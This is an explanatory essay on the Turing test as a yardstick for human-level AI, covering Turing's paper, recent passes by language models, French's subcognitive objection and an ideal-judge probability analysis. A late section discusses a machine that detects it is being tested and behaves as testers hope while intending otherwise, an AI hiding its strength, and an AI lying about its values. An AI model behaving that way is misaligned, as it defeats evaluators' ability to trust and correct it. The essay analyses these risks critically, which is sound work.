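# The Turing test as a benchmark for human-level AI, and the objection that passing it requires knowing what humans want

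## Turing's imitation game and its use as a yardstick for human-level AI

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge puts typed questions to hidden contestants and tries to tell the machine from the human. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". It has since become the best-known yardstick for human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, passed controlled versions of the test in 2024 and 2025, but researchers disagree about what those passes show. They disagree partly about what the test rewards. A contestant does well by sounding the way a judge expects a person to sound, and a machine could be much better or much worse at this than at reasoning.

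### The game Turing described

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaces it with a game. Turing thought that answering the question by studying how people ordinarily use the words would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

Turing first described the game with three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and a judge (C), whom he called the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If the judge asks about hair, he may reply that his is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth, although insisting that she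 is the woman gains her nothing, since the man can say the same.

Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. He replaced the original question with whether the judge would be wrong as often in this game as in the game between a man and a woman. Strictly, the standard for the machine was therefore a man's success at passing for a woman. Later in the paper Turing gave the woman's part to a man, and experimenters have since settled on a simpler form in which a machine and a person each try to convince the judge that they are the human.

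The players in Turing's game communicate by teleprinter, so the judge can neither see nor hear them. Turing wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The judge can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the contestant declines), a chess problem (the contestant finds the mate) and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the contestant answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error. Later in the paper, he considered the objection that a judge could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the judge, so from the start, playing well included knowing how a person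 would get things wrong.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would get computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the contestants correctly after five minutes of questioning. Some writers have since confused this prediction with the test itself and treated fooling the judge in at least 30% of games as the pass mark. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, treat the percentage, the length of the game and the number of exchanges as adjustable, and say that Turing set the first two only for his prediction.

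Turing left much of the test unspecified. He didn't say how many games should be played, and he hardly described the human contestant, who is a woman in one version and a man in another. He wrote only that his forecast concerned an "average" judge, a choice that turns out to matter a great deal. "Passing the Turing test" can therefore refer to quite different results, since a program that passes a five-minute test with one judge may fail an hour-long test with another.

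### What counts as a pass

In the three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine and tries to pick the human. The machine's performance is usually measured by its win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it instead. Turing forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time, which means a win rate of at least 30%. A judge who cannot tell the two apart and guesses produces a win rate of 50%. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the 30% target arbitrary, doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success, and prefer 50%.

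To pass the Turing test, a machine must be hard enough to tell from a human that judges show no significant ability to do so, but an experiment can also produce this result because the judges were not trying or because there were too few games. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, addressed this by also testing ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. By their criterion, a model passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's is. The second condition shows that the judges could detect a machine that differed noticeably from a human.

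In the two-party test the judge talks to a single contestant, human or machine, and says which it is. Turing remarked that examiners often play the game this way, with player B omitted, in what is called a viva voce, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The 50% threshold means less in this form, because a judge can call everyone human or everyone a machine. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, which counted as a pass, but they took actual humans for human in 67%. GPT-4 would have failed if the criterion had been to seem human as often as people do. The three-party form removes this ambiguity, since the judge knows that exactly one contestant is human and can compare the two directly. Jones and Bergen give both facts as reasons for thinking it the harder test.

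### From thought experiment to yardstick

Turing never staged his imitation game. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads it as a thought experiment that Turing built to answer particular critics. On this account, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed for machine intelligence until 1949. Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected that chess is bound by rules, and held that machines would never master language. Turing proposed the conversational test as a concession to them. Some present-day critics of the test want to reverse this change and return to games with fixed rules.

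John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field of AI, took Turing's proposal as a definition of their problem, which was to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. According to Gonçalves, neither thought of running the test. But in 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, described his experiment with it as a striking form of Turing's test, and from the early 1990s the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner sponsored a yearly prize for chatbots in Turing's name. Minsky publicly urged him to revoke it. The entrants were built to win the prize, and judges could tell they were machines by asking quite ordinary questions. In thirty years, no entrant was declared to have passed.

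In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English, fooled 33% of the judges at another event. The organisers, who had adopted Turing's forecast as their threshold, announced that it had passed. The philosopher Markus Pantsar, in Elaph's Arabic article *A Losing Battle for Humanity* (2026), objects that the pose was unfair, since the program's failings were roughly those one would expect of such a boy. Oppy and Dowe add that the trial was far too small to support any claim about an average judge.

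Gonçalves would also exclude any machine that engineers designed specifically to pass. His best evidence is a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it grows into a structure fixed beforehand. This seems too strong a reading of the 1950 paper, in which Turing describes a machine programmed to play the game and make deliberate mistakes. He clearly hoped for a machine that learned, but he did not rule out coaching. The objection still matters, because today's passes rely on a persona prompt, written instructions telling a language model which human character and manner to adopt. In the 2025 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with a persona prompt and 36% without one.

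By the time this happened, many researchers had moved to other standards. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in late 2025, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997 and links its spread to a wish to get away from parlour-game imitation. AGI and human-level AI are near synonyms in most of this debate, but their definitions vary. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A much-cited 2007 definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter refers to an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, without mentioning people. The choice of definition has had financial consequences. Under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights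 last until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration.

### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the experiments.) They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They grant that no single test settles the matter and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But we credit other people with intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way.

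Erika Johnson reports in the university's account of the Comment that the evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is "Turing-test level", meaning basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert level, with gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman, meaning revolutionary scientific discovery. The four hold that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we ask of almost any human. Because the Turing test belongs to the lowest tier, showing that it is weak evidence on its own does not refute the evidence from the expert tier.

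Some critics reject the whole method of inferring intelligence from behaviour. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin revives an old counterexample, a look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. He says it doesn't matter that it would be larger than the visible universe. The example does refute the claim that passing guarantees intelligence, but Chen and his colleagues make a weaker claim. So did Turing on Oppy and Dowe's reading, in which passing gives good but defeasible grounds for attributing intelligence. Maudlin's other argument is more damaging. Inferring a mind from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, so it has to use everything we know, including the fact that engineers built this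 system to produce humanlike text.

Vannacci (2026) makes a similar point in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He writes that we do not know the mechanism behind human thought, but we do know that language models work by statistically optimising token prediction (guessing the next piece of text), and that this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. On his view, to establish general intelligence one would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for. This standard is too strict, because the behaviour of every computer program follows from its instructions, so no digital machine could meet it, however able it became. Yet Vannacci says he does not think AGI is impossible in principle.

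Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, criticize the Turing test itself. They argue that systems such as Eugene Goostman "passed" by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. This is a fair criticism of the 2014 event, but it applies less well to the later experiments, in which judges saw a human and a machine side by side and caught ELIZA most of the time. The three also object that Chen and his colleagues have loosened the meaning of AGI, which used to be flexible and robust competence in unfamiliar settings. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), doubts that there is one thing to define. He considers human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so in his view AI has it in one sense and not in another.

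If Magnus is right, it matters a great deal which abilities a test draws on. One is knowledge of *human preferences*, meaning what people want, like, expect and approve of, including how a judge expects a person to sound. Another is *general problem-solving ability*, sometimes called raw intelligence, which is the capacity to reach stated goals in many settings, whether or not they concern people.

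The objection is that the Turing test rewards a grasp of human preferences, while those who use it as a yardstick want to measure general problem-solving ability. A machine might prove theorems and plan a supply chain as well as anyone alive, and still lose because it does not know when a person would get bored, dodge the question or misspell a word. Turing recognised this problem. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, called the objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. His reply does not address the possibility that a machine might play well because it has learnt what judges listen for, despite having rather little problem-solving ability. The reasons that judges give offer some support for this worry. In the 2025 experiment they cited linguistic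 style and the flow of the conversation much more often than knowledge or reasoning. On this view, a win rate depends on both a grasp of human preferences and problem-solving ability, so neither a pass nor a failure can be read as a measurement of the problem-solving ability that matters for human-level AI.

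## The argument that imitating a person requires knowing what people want

### What a pass draws on

The wrong answer to Turing's sample sum, 34957 plus 70764, illustrates the objection. A computer can add these numbers in well under a millionth of a second, but the contestant answers slowly and is out by exactly 100. The tens column, with the 1 carried from the units, comes to 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The hundreds column should then be 9 plus 7 plus the carried 1, which is 17. Someone who forgets the carry gets 16, writes 6 instead of 7, and arrives at 105621, the answer Turing printed. He may or may not have planned the error, but any schoolteacher would recognise it as a common slip.

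A machine that gave this answer on purpose would need general problem-solving ability, since it has to find the right answer, or nearly, before it can miss it convincingly. It would also need knowledge of human life. People add in columns, take about half a minute over five-digit numbers, and drop carries, but they do not give an answer as far off as 12. It would also need to know something about the particular judge. A judge who thinks machines are infallible will take the mistake as the sign of a person, while one who assumes that everyone has a calculator within reach may find the long pause and the wrong answer suspicious. A prompt and correct answer would give the machine away, so it has to hide its problem-solving ability, and it can work out how to do that only from its knowledge of people.

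Turing did not distinguish between knowing how people answer and knowing what the judge expects of a person. He noticed that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but he thought this was unlikely to make much difference and assumed that the machine should give the answers a person would naturally give. The experiments suggest that the choice of strategy matters a good deal. A machine that imitated the human contestants perfectly would win only half of its three-party games. GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt won 73%, so its conversation was closer to the judges' idea of a person than the real people's was.

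Real people often fail to match judges' idea of a human. In an early two-party experiment that Cameron Jones discussed with Communications of the ACM, judges took the human contestants for human only 63% of the time. Jones attributes this to players expecting the models to do well, which made them more likely to mistake a person for a human-sounding model. The contestants who were misjudged had a lifetime's knowledge of human life, but they lost because they did not match what the judges had in mind.

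### The objection step by step

The objection can be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. A judge decides whether a contestant is human by comparing its answers with what the judge expects a person to say.
2. To give such answers, a machine needs knowledge of human life and of the judge's expectations.
3. A machine could match people in general problem-solving ability and lack this knowledge.
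4. A machine could have this knowledge, or enough of it to last through the test, and fall far short of people in general problem-solving ability.
5. Human-level AI is a matter of general problem-solving ability.
6. Therefore a machine that has reached human level can fail the test, and a machine that has not can pass it.

A capable machine that is not humanlike may fail the test (a *false failure*), and a weak machine may pass because it knows what judges expect (a *false pass*). False failures depend on premise 3 and false passes on premise 4. Either premise could be true without the other, so a defender of the test has to address both, and several of the usual defences address only one.

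Suppose an engineer from another planet has learnt English from technical manuals. A judge asks it to design a footbridge across a forty-metre river, and it correctly works out the loads, chooses the steel and specifies the foundations. The judge then asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a request that the contestant in Turing's paper declines by saying that he never could write poetry. The alien does not know that people are allowed to decline, so it writes fourteen lines about cantilevers. When the judge asks about its weekend, it asks what a weekend is for. The judge correctly concludes within a minute that it is not human, but this verdict does not measure the reasoning that went into the bridge.

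A good bridge engineer does have to know something about people, such as how they walk. The Millennium footbridge in London closed two days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed under the crowd, and people made the sway worse by adjusting their steps to it. But the client can specify how far a bridge may move under a given number of walkers, and the alien can then meet that limit without knowing why anyone cares about it. Nobody can write a comparable specification for small talk, because whether a remark about the weekend sounds right depends on the person who hears it. The only way to meet the requirement is to know what that person would accept.

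A human impostor can also pass falsely. A man who has spent years around engineers may know their jargon, their jokes and their complaints about planning committees without being able to design a bridge that stands up. A judge who cannot check a load calculation will still find him far more convincing than the alien.

A machine can score lower on the Turing test than one that is much worse at solving problems. In the experiment that Jones discussed with Communications of the ACM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed for human in 14% of games and ELIZA in 27%, although GPT-3.5 could write working computer programs and ELIZA mostly turned its users' phrases into questions. ELIZA's result was not a false pass, because both programs scored well below the human contestants.

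### Turing's version and his answer

Turing reversed the game to explain how a thinking machine could fail it. A man pretending to be the machine would do very poorly, because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. No one would conclude from this that he could not think, so a machine that fails to pass for a man may be thinking too.

Turing's reply, that one machine playing well would be enough to set the worry aside, is a good answer to his own question. As he explains a little later in the paper, he is asking whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the game, not whether all of them would or whether those of his day would. One success would settle that question, however many able machines failed. But people who use the test as a benchmark are asking about a particular machine, and if it is able but fails, the test has measured it wrongly. Turing's answer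 doesn't apply to this use, and he did not say that it would.

The usual comparison is with flight. The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts that a human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a human, just as aeroplanes do not fly as birds do. But he adds that although aeroplanes fly faster and further than a more birdlike machine would, we still cannot rise from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and "a little more bird would not be all bad." So the comparison supports the objection less clearly than people tend to assume. A machine that is unlike us may lack something we would want from it, and then its failure in the test is partly deserved.

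### Questions that only a human upbringing prepares one for

The psychologist Robert French gave the objection its most developed form in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, give up, and settle on a test instead. They watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, run any experiment they like, and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which. The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, albatrosses, and perhaps every seagull from anywhere else. French concludes that the islanders have a test for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that Turing likewise gave us a test for intelligence as practised by human beings.

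French did not deny that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thought no machine would pass unless it had experienced the world as we have, which would make the test useless in practice. His evidence was a class of questions he called subcognitive, whose answers reveal unconscious associations between a person's concepts. He assumed that the judge may try the questions beforehand on a sample of people, and that the judge, the sample and the human contestant share a culture.

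In his first example the judge uses a standard laboratory task in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "butter" sooner if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The judge measures these differences in the sample the day before the test, gives both contestants the same task, and picks as human the one whose timings are closer to the sample's average. To pass, a machine would need to know how strongly each concept brings every other to mind, including the order in which people open the flour, break the eggs and put a cake in the oven.

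French expected critics to call this unfair, since reaction times seem to have nothing to do with intelligence, so he offered questions that look more respectable. Some ask contestants to rate made-up names from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. "Flugblogs" is a dreadful name for a cereal because it calls to mind "ugh", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" sounds ugly too, but it also recalls "snugly" and "cuddly", which outweigh the ugliness for a bear but not for a film star. Other questions use ordinary words, asking contestants to rate dry leaves as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Almost everyone who has been a child will understand the question about leaves, though no definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them.

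French would also have contestants rate jokes for funniness, lines of verse for beauty and slogans for their power to sell a product. These questions come close to asking contestants what people like. French's paper is therefore the clearest early statement of the objection that passing the test requires knowing what people want, though he writes in terms of associations and culture.

French's most important claim is that banning such questions can't repair the test. He argues that some of Turing's own sample questions also depend on unconscious associations, as would some in any sufficiently broad set. A judge who is free to ask about anything will therefore inevitably test for a human upbringing. French adds that intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders through sparrows and dogs to adult humans, and that a useful test would reflect this. A win rate instead measures how closely a machine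 resembles a person, so a dog and a pocket calculator would both score zero.

The argument claims that answering like a person requires a person's associations, and that a machine can get these only by living something like a human life, falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. The second claim has held up less well. The Canadian computer scientist Peter Turney challenged it in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), which answered a sample of French's questions using statistics from a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. The program had no human experience and needed only to find which words people tend to use together. French had allowed that a programmer might enter some associations by hand, and thought the space of made-up words too large for this to get very far, but he had not considered a machine that extracted them from text in bulk.

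Language models do the same thing on a far larger scale, and their passes in 2024 and 2025 make it hard to maintain that only something that has lived a human life can pass the test. These results do not quite refute French, because the judges had five minutes and no polls to consult. French still held his view in 2000, when *Peeking Behind the Screen* called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for anything but a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human being.

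However, Turney's result does not strengthen the case for the test. If a simple program with a search engine can rate dry leaves as a hiding place, a good rating is poor evidence of intelligence. French worried that his questions would expose every machine, however capable. But once machines could learn the answers from text, a weak machine could look human by answering them well.

### A test that a machine might pass too late

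French and Turing were arguing about what should count as intelligent. On internet forums about AI risk, people used the objection to question whether the test would give enough warning. If a machine could transform or endanger the world long before it could pass for a person, a society that waited for it to pass the test would learn of the danger too late.

An early version of the argument appeared in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), the first week's discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. A participant called SteveG argued that the skills that could make a machine dangerous differ from the mix a person has. Systems that are quite deficient compared with people may still be extremely dangerous, so checking whether a machine can do everything a person can is the wrong test. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent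 alignment researcher, broadly agreed, but added that human abilities combined with alien values would be sufficient for concern, even if they were not necessary.

Grace explains in her notes for the session why the timing goes wrong. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, then the first machine to qualify will be much better than people at many of them, because its skills will not all reach human level at the same time. Predictions about what human-level machines will do may therefore come true before any machine is technically human-level. A machine cannot pass a Turing test until it has every skill the test requires, and for a machine unlike us, the last of these might well be imitating a person.

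The following week, in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, one participant proposed watching for machines that can outwit us instead of machines with human-level ability. A trading program might take over the world economy in a day while lacking most human abilities. Another participant expected superintelligence to arrive before human-level machines, because a machine with a decisive advantage does not need all the human skills. The most interesting response was that people can outwit bats without being able to navigate by echo, so outwitting a creature does not require sharing its abilities. But if people use the same mental machinery for strategy as for everything else, a machine that could outwit us might also be able to learn our other skills, even playing the didgeridoo.

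Other forum contributors have applied the argument to the Turing test. One guessed that passing for human before a panel of trained judges is probably harder than developing molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, and would be suspicious of any program that passed for human first. A group of forecasters had defined general AI by an adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try hard to catch the machine. In response to the complaint that judges might still find ways to pick out an AI long after it could take over the world, the group said they had told their forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore such edge cases. That instruction is sensible, but it implies that the test as defined was not what they wanted to predict.

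Events have contradicted the simplest form of the argument. Language models passed five-minute tests with ordinary judges in 2024 and 2025, before anyone had developed molecular nanotechnology. The ability to talk like a person came early because the internet held an enormous amount of human conversation. The argument still holds for long tests with expert judges, since small differences from a person could remain detectable for as long as anyone looked for them.

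A participant in Grace's group, mvp9, took the rationale of the Turing test to be that language extends into all of human thought, so a machine could hardly master language without mastering the rest. But mvp9 also thought that translation programs might in time become indistinguishable from competent native speakers by recognising patterns in a massive amount of translated text, without understanding any of it.

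### Replies to the objection

The most common reply is that Turing offered a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. French's islanders treat their seagull test the same way and pass no judgement on a machine that fails it. Oppy and Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore call the charge of chauvinism, that the test recognises only minds able to converse with us, "completely beside the point". They also suggest that any two intelligent beings could hold some kind of conversation with good translators. Even if so, the alien engineer could converse perfectly well and still lose, because winning requires being mistaken for a person.

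The reply resolves the problem of false failures for anyone who wants to know whether machines can think at all. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a given machine has reached human level, and who will draw conclusions from a failure whether or not they follow. Oppy and Dowe answer the problem of false passes separately. They grant that ELIZA has fooled ordinary observers for quite extended periods, and that a cleverly designed but unintelligent program might fool almost everyone for five minutes. But the test requires a machine to survive questioning, over many trials, by someone who knows that one of the two contestants is a machine. The strength of this answer depends on how rigorously the judges question the contestants.

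A bolder reply denies premise 5. Understanding people is a large part of what human intelligence is for, and a machine that could not teach, negotiate, comfort or persuade would not match us across the range of intellectual tasks. Jones says the test could show whether a customer service chatbot, for instance, deals with people in ways they are comfortable with, which he calls flexible social intelligence. He finds it difficult to say whether the test can identify more general intelligence, partly because we understand human intelligence so poorly. The reply is correct if human-level AI means the ability to do almost everything people can do. That definition has to include social skill, so the alien engineer is not at human level, though it may be far above it in engineering.

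But the Turing test relies on an unusual social skill, which is hiding what one is from a stranger. Oppy and Dowe imagine a machine that refuses, for moral reasons, to lie or pretend. It might understand people better than anyone alive, yet it would fail when asked "Are you a machine?" Even if social skill counts as intelligence, a machine with plenty of it could still use it to hide weak reasoning. Marcus makes this complaint in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* about GPT-4.5, whose success depended on instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang.

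One can also deny premise 3, at least in the long run. A machine with general ability could study people as it studies anything else, and would then know what judges expect. The alien engineer could learn this from a library in a few months. Turing had shown that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, so, he argued, one computer could in principle do any computing job. But he noted that someone has to program it afresh for each machine it mimics. Similarly, a machine that could learn to be like us may not yet have done so, and the test detects only whether it has.

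This is the best reply to the false failure. It implies that an able learner fails because it has not yet had the exposure or has not been asked to make the effort. It would therefore be better to test learning directly, by giving machines and people something new to both and measuring how fast they learn it. French reached a similar view. He thought that general intelligence might be best discussed in terms of forming categories, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment, and that philosophers of AI might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it.

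In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test against the worry about false passes. He thought the only version of any theoretical interest was the unrestricted test, in which the judge may ask anything one could ask a person. In his view, people who doubt the test forget about off-the-wall questions and so underestimate what a machine would need to answer them. He also warned that weakened versions were everywhere and would lead us to judge machines too generously. In the unrestricted test, a judge can set a chess problem, as Turing did, type out an abstract puzzle made of coloured squares, or ask a machine that talks well about bridges to design one.

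The judge's freedom to ask anything helps only to the extent that the judge uses it and can assess the answers. Even if Dennett is right, a question separates the contestants only if the human does better on it. The judge learns nothing from a problem that neither can solve, and a problem that only the machine can solve will count against it.

People can also prepare for a test. Forum writers often cite Campbell's law here, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once decisions depend on it. One of them imagines an inspector who is delighted with some fourteen-year-olds' answers about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, then learns that the principal foresaw the questions and the school has taught nothing else for three years. Similarly, passing the Turing test would be strong evidence of intelligence in a machine built to track rats across a city, but much weaker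 evidence in one designed to pass. The suggested remedy was to vary the tests and keep them secret, but another contributor replied that a judge who can ask anything already does this.

French and Dennett both think that the unrestricted Turing test is extraordinarily hard and that anything that passed it would be intelligent. Together, their arguments pose a problem for anyone who wants a version that neither fails intelligent machines nor passes unintelligent ones. Every freedom that lets the judge expose a weak machine also lets the judge expose an able one that lacks human experiences, such as hiding in a pile of leaves. Restricting the questions or the time lets the able machine pass, but it lets the weak one pass too. The length and rules of a test therefore determine which error is more likely, and I see nothing in either man's argument that would let a tester avoid both.

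### Whether a machine that passes must share our values

Some writers hope that if a machine must know what people want in order to pass the Turing test, then a machine that passes will be safe. Whether it would be safe is a question for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

The strongest version of the argument concerns an AI that copies one particular person. Suppose that in every situation the machine takes each possible action with the same probability as that person would. Then it will do harm exactly as often as the person would, and if the person is reasonably decent, so is the machine. No one has to work out what is right. One participant in the debate said that an AI with the values of a sexist but otherwise decent uncle would be aligned enough for him.

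This argument is valid and nearly true by definition, but it refers to "every situation", and a test covers only a few. A machine that understands people well enough to pass can presumably also work out that someone is testing it. Whether or not its goals are human, it may then do what the testers hope to see, whatever it intends to do later. A critic compared the case to a bank that advertises a job on a forum for gifted con artists and then screens the applicants for honesty. The screening can't distinguish applicants who are honest from those who are good at seeming so.

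The defender answered that a machine either is or isn't indistinguishable from a person, whether or not anyone has tested it, just as a building has a centre of mass whether or not anyone has measured it. On this view, a machine that later robs the bank was never indistinguishable. This reply saves the conclusion but gives up the test, because whoever must decide whether to release a machine has only the record of what it has done so far.

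The defender also proposed building such a machine by using an AI somewhat better than people to generate training material for a smaller model. The smaller model would have enough capacity to imitate a person but not enough to also hold a hidden plan. Critics replied that the original AI would be powerful enough to be hiding its strength already. The proposal might work, but talking to the finished model would not show that it had.

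Passing an ordinary Turing test, a five-minute conversation with a stranger, is even weaker evidence for the hopeful conclusion that a machine will do what people want. A swindler also has to know what his victims want, and a machine that knows people's wishes could serve, exploit or ignore them.

The same distinction underlies a dispute about language models and the difficulty of alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its warnings about advanced AI, had long stressed how hard it is to tell a machine what we want. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a wishing device that, when asked to get someone's mother away from the centre of a burning building, does so without regard to whether she survives. Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4, released in 2023, plainly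 had the common sense to avoid such mistakes, and some observers concluded that MIRI had been wrong. MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post, takes a position between the two. It accepts that MIRI never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, but distinguishes understanding from what MIRI called value identification, which means having an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. An AI might understand our values but lie about them or stay silent, and its understanding would then be no use to us. GPT-4 openly rates outcomes as good or bad, about as reliably as an average person in the author's judgement. MIRI had described producing such a function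 as a hard problem in its own right, so the post concludes that this part of alignment is easier than MIRI had made out. It says explicitly that the problem of getting an AI to care about human values remains.

The evidence for this reading is fairly good. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and in 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. They had expected knowledge of people to come late, as had the forum contributor who ranked passing for human above nanotechnology. Because that knowledge came early, researchers can question a machine about human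 values while the machine is still too weak to do great harm.

How much this eases alignment depends on what happens when a powerful system acts on such ratings. Ratings that match an average person's on ordinary cases may go wrong on the strange and extreme outcomes that a system optimising hard for high ratings would find. MIRI's researchers also argued that a system can understand what its makers intended without caring about it, and GPT-4's good sense doesn't answer that argument. Humans, for example, have learned that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. GPT-4 generally did what its users meant as well as describing it, which is some evidence of more than understanding, but that evidence is limited because GPT-4 had little power and few chances to gain by doing otherwise.

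## What a perfect judge could detect

Real judges ask dull questions and have mistaken ideas about how people talk, so a machine's win rate always depends on the judge as well as the machine. One can remove the judge's failings from the result by imagining an *ideal judge*, who knows exactly how likely a human and the machine are to give each possible answer and uses that knowledge perfectly. Nobody could be such a judge, but the ideal judge's success rate can be worked out with elementary probability theory, and no real judge can exceed it.

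### Two lotteries

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) analyses software for detecting AI-written essays using two probability distributions over all possible texts, one for a human writer and one for the machine. In a two-party Turing test, the text is one contestant's side of the conversation, and the judge has to decide which distribution it came from. If human and machine are equally likely beforehand, the judge's best rule is to choose whichever was more likely to produce that text.

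Suppose the judge may ask only for Turing's sum, 34957 plus 70764, and that the replies fall into three kinds with these made-up probabilities:

| Reply | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wrong total | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ideal judge labels a respondent a machine if it gives the correct total and a human otherwise. This rule correctly identifies 70% of the machines and 50% of the humans, so the judge is right 60% of the time when machines and humans are equally common.

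The general formula uses the *total variation distance* between the two lotteries, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

Here H(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the human and the machine give answer x. In the example the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.2. It is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when no answer can come from both. For each answer, the judge's errors come from the less likely source. The smaller probabilities in the table are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, or 1 − TV. The judge errs half that often, and so

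ideal judge's accuracy = ½ + ½ TV

which gives 60% again. Thinking harder about the reply wouldn't help, because the remaining errors come from answers that both contestants really do give. Asking something else might. Schnell points out that Turing's judge can choose each question in the light of the last answer, whereas an essay detector has to make do with words already on the page. An ideal judge would choose the questions on which human and machine differ most, so the distance that matters is the largest one that questioning can bring out in the time allowed.

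### The 50% ceiling

In the three-party test, the ideal judge works out how many times more likely a human would be than the machine to give each contestant's answers, and picks the contestant with the higher ratio. In the example, the ratio is 2 for a wrong total, 1.5 for a refusal and about 0.7 for a correct total. Across the nine possible pairs of replies, with ties broken by a coin toss, the judge picks the human 60.5% of the time. This is slightly better than in the two-party test, and it can never be worse, since the judge could always ignore one contestant and apply the two-party rule to the other.

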